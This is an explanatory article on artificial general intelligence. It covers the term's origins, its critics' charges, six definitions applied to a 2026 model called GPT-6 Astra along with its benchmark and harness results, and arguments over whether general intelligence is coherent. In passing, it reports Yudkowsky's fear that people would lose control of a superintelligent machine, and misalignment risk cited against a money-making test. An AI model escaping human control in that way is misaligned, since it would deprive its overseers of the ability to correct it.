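# Artificial general intelligence: critiques of the concept, and the charge that it excuses dropping social commitments

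## What AGI means, where the term came from and what its critics charge

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, though its exact meaning is disputed. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, nonetheless name AGI as their goal. Critics in universities and policy institutes argue that the term is confused and that using it harms the public.

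The dispute sharpened on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Elsewhere in the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, points out that OpenAI's launch page does not declare that Astra is AGI.

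A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been less enthusiastic about the term, calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to a second-hand account in the Hindustan Times's *GPT-6 Astra*. But he has used the term himself. Axios (2026) reported that at a preview of Astra for important customers, he predicted that the model would invent things that matter and added, "That's a very AGI-like thing." Windows Central quotes him saying of AGI on a podcast that "we never defined that". However, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

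### From a paper on nanotechnology to a company mission

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. An answer on Stack Exchange reproduces the passage. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They could imitate the brain's design but did not have to. His test of usefulness in industry and war is similar to the economic test that OpenAI later adopted.

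The people who made the term popular had not read Gubrud's paper. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher now at the SingularityNET Foundation, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, a blog post of August 2011, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

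The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for much the same idea. Goertzel objected that the opposite label, "weak", seemed a needless insult to the makers of a program like Deep Blue, which played chess very well. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis they associate with John Searle, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" also recalled the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But Goertzel found fault with all three words in "artificial general intelligence". He thought "artificial" suggested a mere tool and that no real system would ever be totally general, and he wrote that nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence means outside some very abstract mathematics.

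In those years, outsiders used the term to identify themselves. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes a small community that persisted through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, one of the field's recurrent slumps, when researchers who talked of building thinking machines could be dismissed as cranks. If Goertzel's dates are right, this community existed before the term did. The AI Now Institute, a New York policy research organisation and one of the critics, has a different emphasis. Following the journalist Brian Merchant, it presents AGI as a counterpoint to "expert systems", programs that applied explicit rules within one small domain. On this account, most of the field then turned to deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data, and interest in AGI revived only in the 2010s, when companies adopted the term.

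The term reached them partly through Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in London with Demis Hassabis. OpenAI wrote of "human-level AI" in its founding announcement in December 2015 and has pursued AGI by name since its 2018 charter, as Mint's *How OpenAI's Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles* recounts. In March 2023 Microsoft, by then OpenAI's main backer, published a paper on GPT-4 titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

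By 2025 the term AGI was widely used in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk had founded xAI with the mission of building AGI, that Hassabis had told reporters the world was "on the cusp" of it, and that Mark Zuckerberg had committed Meta to "building full general intelligence". OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that he disliked the term, though he describes the same idea as a data centre full of geniuses.

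Some industry leaders have since said that AGI is close or already here. Some months before Astra, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. At about the same time, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI already existed, but he defined it as an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also said that 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building another Nvidia.

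### Generality and level of ability

Narrow AI does one kind of task, and can do it better than any human. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives the standard examples: Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; and AlphaFold, which works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold does this better than any human scientist, but it cannot play chess.

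Everyday talk about "smarter" machines tends to conflate how well a system performs with how many different kinds of thing it can do. Musser's example of a system with high performance but little range is a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. A child, by contrast, has modest ability across an enormous range. The distinction was made well before the current dispute, since Goertzel mentions in his 2011 post that he had given a formal definition of generality that separates it from degree of intelligence.

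Large language models have made the distinction between narrow and general AI contentious. These programs, which include the models behind ChatGPT, are trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which appears to be a single narrow task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this task is special because predicting text well requires knowledge about the world as well as grammar, and because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of requests. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. In their view, the first language models were general but not very good. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, another of the early AGI researchers, disagrees. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from far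 less text than present models, which take in much of the internet.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental tasks. The early AGI researchers expected it to follow from AGI, since they saw no reason why progress should stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". According to Agüera y Arcas, many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious, which is a separate question. Someone who announces AGI may therefore be claiming broad ability, human-level skill, or something well beyond it, and the listener often cannot tell which.

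### What the critics charge

The most familiar complaint is that the concept is ill-defined. The best-known critics on this point are Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), who wrote the book *The AI Con*. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) write that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning" and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe following. They compare OpenAI's charter with Zuckerberg's admission that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" and with a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. The AI Now Institute adds that outsiders find it hard to contest claims about AGI without clarity on what it is or when it is due.

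Other critics object to AGI as a north-star goal, a single distant aim that steers a whole research field. A 2025 paper led by Borhane Blili-Hamelin argues that researchers should stop treating AGI this way and says the preoccupation with it is "supercharging bad science", a phrase the AI Now Institute quotes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the book *AI Snake Oil*, published the essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone* the same year. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on the history of ideas about human extinction, trace the goal to a cluster of utopian movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym of the movements' names, and through them to eugenics.

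Another charge is that talk of AGI and its dangers distracts from the harm AI systems already do through biased decisions, surveillance, poor working conditions and emissions. The AI Now Institute argues that the belief that a race to AGI has its own momentum gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. It also criticizes people who warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In its view, these warnings advertise the power of the products they describe.

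The social-contract charge is the most political of the four. Hanna and Bender write that claims of AGI "are a cover for abandoning the current social contract". A social commitment here is an obligation to the public that an institution has accepted by law, pledge or custom. The charge is that the promise of AGI serves as an excuse for dropping such commitments, on the reasoning that there is no need to keep funding a slow remedy if a machine will soon supply a complete one. Their examples include Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who has said that we need not worry about the emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change.

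A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. The term could be badly defined, for example, and still name a good direction for research, or it could be clear and still serve as an excuse. All four claims also differ from doubts about whether AGI is close. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, complains that society is making a trillion-dollar bet on AGI being close when language models are "deeply flawed imitators". He objects to a forecast and a technology, and an engineer who wants AGI could agree with him.

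### The opposing view

Defenders of the concept reply that a system with human-level ability across all kinds of task would differ in kind from today's specialised tools, that several well-funded companies are trying to build one, and that preparation has to come first because it may be too late afterwards. They can argue this with only a rough idea of where development is heading, without an agreed definition. Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, an international network for research on the future, put the argument to the United Nations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, he observes that governments have written principles for narrow AI but have given little attention to the conditions under which AGI should begin. He argues that those conditions will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity, and that a global system of governance will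 have to enforce them. OpenAI, in principles reported by Mint, similarly expects periods when it will have to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious problems of safety and alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) before it goes further.

The concept's defenders disagree about whether AGI should be built. Legg and Hassabis built a laboratory to pursue it, and Altman and Brockman run a company whose charter includes that goal, whatever Altman now thinks of the word. Goertzel has promoted AGI for more than two decades but is not convinced that it is here. He told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, takes the prospect as seriously as any of them but wants to prevent it because he expects that people would lose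 control of a superintelligent machine.

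## Six definitions of AGI applied to one model

Whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI depends on the definition. Six published definitions cover most of the positions in the debate. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence in 2007, and in 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, equated intelligence with efficiency in learning. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided AGI into levels, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI already existed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns tests of human cognition into a score out of 100%.

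Astra clearly qualifies as AGI only under undemanding definitions. For most of the others, nobody has published the measurement needed to decide whether it qualifies.

| Definition | What it measures | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Performance at economically valuable work | Cannot be judged |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Reward across all computable environments | Cannot be judged, for any system |
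| Chollet (2019) | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Not shown, despite a near-perfect score on one benchmark |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | Performance and generality, in levels | Yes for "Emerging AGI"; cannot be judged for "Competent AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten domains of human cognition | No published score; probably not |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Breadth of topics and tasks | Yes, as earlier models did |

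### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works largely unsupervised and outperforms people at more than half of economically valuable work. The charter does not specify how to measure that half, which could be counted in occupations, hours or wages. It also does not exclude physical work, so a model that outperformed people at every office job would still not cover much of the work done in a hospital or on a building site.

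OpenAI's closest thing to a test of this definition is a benchmark called GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They work in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI's launch page for Astra lists about 40 test results, but none for GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called the omission odd because Brockman was presenting the model as the dawn of AGI.

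An outside measurement by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, comes close. The company adapted the GDPval tasks and found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings express how often one competitor beats another, and on the usual scale a 45-point gap means that Astra's work would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol's. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped working too soon. But the test only compared the models with each other, so it doesn't show how either compares with a professional.

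Astra's other scores on professional work are mixed. OpenAI reports that it scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and 40.9% on a set of internal data science tasks. Both are well above Sol's scores, but OpenAI gives no human score for either, so the charter's question can't be answered yet. A GDPval score for Astra would help, though even a very high one would cover only a selection of tasks, and most jobs include work that can't be handed over in a written brief.

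Hendrycks and colleagues object to all economic tests of this kind, including the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. A product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

### Reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not mention humans at all. They described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

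Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, any system that receives observations and chooses actions, and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The total, Υ (capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

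The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight, which halves with every additional bit of complexity. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complex one of 6 bits, with weights of 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that collected 0.9 of the reward in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.114. An agent that collected 0.5 and 0.9 would score about 0.077, even though it did far better in the complex environment. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting as a form of Occam's razor. It favors simpler environments, but the sum still rewards an agent for doing well in all of them.

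Nobody can compute the total. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program that might produce the same environment. Some of these programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. K depends on the programming language used to measure length, too, and for simple environments, which carry most of the weight, a different language can change which of two agents scores higher.

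Astra therefore has no universal intelligence score, and neither does any other system or person. Even a score would not show whether Astra is an AGI, because the formula sets no threshold for AGI. This definition is the most exact of the six, and its use is theoretical. For instance, researchers can use it to prove that AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter had described earlier, is the most intelligent agent possible by this measure, although no computer could run it.

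### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. If one program learns to play a game well after ten million practice rounds and another reaches the same standard after a hundred, both will score the same on a test of playing strength. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it gets) and the difficulty of generalisation (how far the new task departs from the practice). His formula roughly divides this difficulty by the sum of priors and experience.

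Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of benchmarks based on this idea. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach that goal. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline, and reports that people can solve every game.

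On the part of the benchmark that ARC Prize keeps mostly private, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the provider adapter. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness is minimal, works the same way for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself during the game. The provider adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long conversations. For Astra, it kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used "compaction", which condenses a conversation when it grows too long.

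OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, explains why this matters. It reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex already use both settings.

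The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the effort setting, while on the adapter it never scored below 96.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra got its lowest adapter score with reasoning effort set to none. That score is 34 points above its best on the standard harness. The article also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, had printed between Astra's 99.9% on the adapter and Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement in one generation.

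Other models may gain as much from extra software. Strands Agents, which makes open-source tools for building AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the company's harness and 30.16% without it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, a near-perfect score is evidence about a model together with its software. Whether that counts against Astra depends on whether the software is considered part of the system. A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and it seems harsh to take that memory away from a model and then compare the two.

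The evidence on efficiency is better than the headline scores, because it bears directly on what Chollet wanted to measure. ARC Prize compared the number of actions Astra needed with the median for people who completed the same level. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels. Even the standard result may not be below the human level. The score rewards efficiency as well as completion, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. (Astra's 62.7% comes from a different set of games, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.)

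ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness, which Astra has not done. It now reports the two kinds of result separately because it considers them answers to different questions. By Chollet's definition, which covers any skill a human can learn, Astra has shown efficient learning in only one family of puzzles.

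### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues tried to replace the single threshold for AGI with a grid that rates systems by their generality and by how well they perform compared with people. The examples are the ones they gave in 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work, as on Mechanical Turk |
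| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

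Morris and colleagues call a system general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rate it by the level it reaches on most of those tasks, so a "Competent AGI" may be superhuman at a few and poor at others. They put autonomy on a separate scale and treat it as a decision about how people use a system, so a very capable model can still serve as just a tool.

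Astra is at least an Emerging AGI, since ChatGPT was one in 2023. It is less clear whether Astra has reached the Competent level, which Morris and colleagues considered closest to what most people had meant by AGI. On some tasks it is far above the median skilled adult. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, where the best earlier bound was 240. But the Competent level covers most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks. They described what a suitable benchmark would need and left others to build it. Until someone does, one can argue for either the Emerging or the Competent level.

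The consultancy Forrester already uses the label "competent AGI" without the grid of Morris and colleagues. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it applies the label to Astra, announcing that the model meets a definition Forrester published 13 months earlier. That definition requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. On the grid, a system that is effective only within a specific domain belongs in the narrow column.

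### A score over ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and analysing which results rise and fall together. For each of ten abilities from the theory, the paper describes tasks adapted from tests for people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% is an AGI.

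| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

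GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from long-term memory or speed. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes ordinary tasks such as recalling today what somebody said yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call this pattern "jagged".

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using an arithmetic mean for the total score, because strength in one ability can then make up for the absence of another and hide it in the total.

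A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's total would be zero because one of its ten scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a high total can hide a serious gap. They write that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all the scores alongside the total. They also accept that equal weights are only one reasonable choice.

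Their paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra's total is unknown, though it would very likely be above 57% and below 100%. Astra would probably lose marks for accuracy of recall, where the test gives up to 4% for not making things up and GPT-5 received 0%. On Artificial Analysis's own knowledge test, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. This rate measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it does not know.

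Memory is harder to score. According to OpenAI's launch page, Astra can keep notes in Codex as it works and search earlier parts of a long session. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to cover a weakness, as when developers give a model a very long text to read because it cannot learn from experience. Astra would score higher with a grader who accepts the notes as memory than with one who requires lasting changes inside the model. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on which memory aids count as part of the system.

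### Breadth without a standard of skill

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition is the easiest of the six to meet. In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an AGI is roughly a system that people can instruct and that works across a wide variety of topics, tasks, languages and modalities (such as text, images and sound). They named ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude as examples, and argued that the most important parts of AGI were already in place despite these models' many flaws. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that also had many flaws but that historians now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

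Astra qualifies because it can do everything those models could and more. But if ChatGPT was an AGI in 2023, the "AGI era" that Brockman welcomed at Astra's launch had begun about three years earlier.

The definition's weak point is the phrase "most important parts". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, observe that it treats whatever language models did badly at the time as less important. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves acknowledged that this included arithmetic and sticking to facts. They give no reason why these should matter less than translation or writing code, and Gary Marcus considers arithmetical and logical reasoning a necessary part of AGI. Later models have largely overcome the weakness in arithmetic, as Astra's mathematics results suggest, but they still have trouble sticking to facts.

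### What the definitions disagree about

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examined a larger set of definitions and classified the disagreements between them. They argue that each definition reflects a judgement about which abilities are worth having or which machines are worth building, and that people who define AGI often present these judgements as technical decisions.

Morris and colleagues reject economic value as the only standard because a definition based on paid work treats other work as less important. Definitions also differ on physical tasks. Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out, but Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine goes into an average American home and makes coffee. Astra would fail that test because it has no body.

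Definitions also differ over whose intelligence a machine has to match. Most use a single person as the standard, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the combined problem-solving capacity of humanity. Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves the goals its environment rewards, which leaves out the ability to judge whether those goals are worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that someone who counted such judgement as part of intelligence would want to build a different kind of machine, one that could dissent from its instructions. Their taxonomy also includes disagreements over whether an AGI must think like a human, whether a definition has to be measurable, and whether researchers should look for a single general factor in machines, as psychologists have in people.

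Even definitions meant to be neutral involve value judgments. Morris and colleagues want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that these purposes may require different definitions. They also note that Morris and colleagues reject a rival test, in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because it could create risks of misalignment. That reason may be sensible, but it is a view about what people ought to build.

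This explains why researchers choose different definitions, but most of the gaps in Astra's results come from missing measurements. OpenAI could partly close one gap by publishing a GDPval score, and any competent group of testers could work through the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

### A procedure for judging claims

If no definition is likely to win, one response is to set rules for using the ones there are. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint of June 2026, proposes a framework for doing this. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

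- whether one can turn it into a test with an agreed result
- whether it requires breadth across different domains, fixed in advance
- whether it is explicit about autonomy
- whether it specifies the people or other standard for comparison
- whether its meaning stays stable over time

The framework then adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones does not combine the ratings into a total, because a total would hide the differences.

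OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five questions. Its audit records that a laboratory wrote the definition and keeps the authority to revise it. The definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues do best on testability, breadth and standard of comparison. The levels of Morris and colleagues are strong on breadth and autonomy but only partly testable. Aguilera Briones cautions that the human tests Hendrycks and colleagues borrow have a long record with people, but that this does not establish their construct validity (the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure) when a machine takes them.

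Aguilera Briones tested the framework on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under a definition based on performance at tasks the claimant could choose. It failed under the ten-ability score and Chollet's definition, and was undecided under the economic one. According to this analysis, the claim sounded convincing because it compared AI systems with a well-educated adult without requiring them to have such an adult's full range of abilities.

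Some of that evidence is now out of date. The verdict on Chollet's definition relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the current benchmark, and OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra. No one else has tested the framework either. One person selected the definitions, scored them and ran the trial, and Aguilera Briones says independent raters still have to check whether they would reach the same scores. The framework's questions suit public verdicts, such as whether a regulation or a contract term applies. Someone who needs an early warning of danger could be better served by a vaguer definition, even one that gives false alarms.

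### Disagreement over the word and over the concept

The results for Astra make it hard to defend announcing AGI without specifying a definition. Fried reported that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Since users can choose among definitions that give different answers, a claim of AGI has no settled meaning until the speaker names one. Critics who find the public use of the term confused are right on this point.

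A term can refer to something real even when its definitions disagree. Biologists use more than twenty definitions of a species, which disagree about many bacteria and about animals that sometimes interbreed, but they do not conclude that the difference between a horse and an oak is a matter of convention. Definitions of AGI also agree about clear cases. None would count a pocket calculator, and all those that set a threshold would count a system that could learn and do every kind of mental work as well as the best people. Most of the disagreement is about borderline cases, such as Astra.

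The different answers are also weaker evidence of incoherence than their number suggests. Showing that two definitions conflict requires a system that passes one and fails the other. Astra clearly passes two definitions, if the Emerging level counts, and probably fails the ten-ability score. The other answers are unknown. People with very different opinions of AI can also agree on a definition. Hendrycks and Song's co-authors include both Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to AGI, and Eric Schmidt, who expects AGI to solve climate change.

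Definitions of a species, however, work as well as they do because most of them rest on shared ancestry. Definitions of AGI would have a similar foundation if a machine's progress on one measure of mental ability tended to bring progress on the rest. GPT-5 gives reason to doubt this, because it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

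## Whether general intelligence is a coherent property

Better measurements can settle arguments about AGI only if general intelligence is a property that something can have. Several critics deny that it is, arguing that no system could be truly general, that any choice of what counts as intelligence is a value judgement, that mental ability is many things and not one, or that the idea descends from attempts to rank human races. All four arguments contain some truth, but none shows that the concept is incoherent.

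### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mathematical argument against generality relies on the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert published a version for machine learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, one for search and optimisation in 1997. Roughly, no learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

Suppose, for example, that a hidden rule takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Two learners have seen that 00 gives 0 and 01 gives 1, and must predict the outputs for 10 and 11. Four rules fit what they have seen. Learner A assumes the output equals the second input, so it predicts 0 and then 1. Learner B assumes the output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ, so it predicts 1 and then 0.

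| Hidden rule | Output for 10 | Output for 11 | Correct predictions, learner A | Correct predictions, learner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only for the input 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the second input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 if the inputs differ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 if either input is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **1** | **1** |

Both learners get half their predictions right on average, as would a learner that tossed a coin. For any unseen input, half of the remaining rules give 1 and half give 0, whatever the learner has seen so far. With m unseen inputs, 2^m rules remain, and every method averages m/2 correct predictions across them.

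This result depends on giving every rule equal weight, and almost all rules have no pattern. A rule with 20 inputs can be written as a list of about a million outputs, one for each combination of inputs. Fewer than one in a thousand of these rules have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list. The rest are practically noise, which no learner can predict and few people need to. The problems people face, such as forecasting rain or reading a contract, are full of regularities, and a method that exploits common regularities will beat one that doesn't. A defender of AGI can therefore say that a system is general relative to the tasks the actual world presents, which the theorem does not rule out.

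Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They reject Legg and Hutter's formula as unachievable on these grounds, but that formula gives simpler environments more weight, so the theorem's equal weighting doesn't apply to it. They also argue that a system that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is true if every task needs separate effort, but many tasks share requirements. Someone who learns to read once can use the skill for law, chemistry and cookery.

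### LeCun and Hassabis on human specialisation

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote that paper, had made a broader claim in December 2025, when he was about to leave Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he told a podcast there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. People are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. He added that computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

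Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He was impressed that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

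Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues answered that the theoretical point hardly matters. Even if brains are approximate Turing machines, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general, they argue, because they cannot see what they are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster, who is good at chess by human standards, although it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

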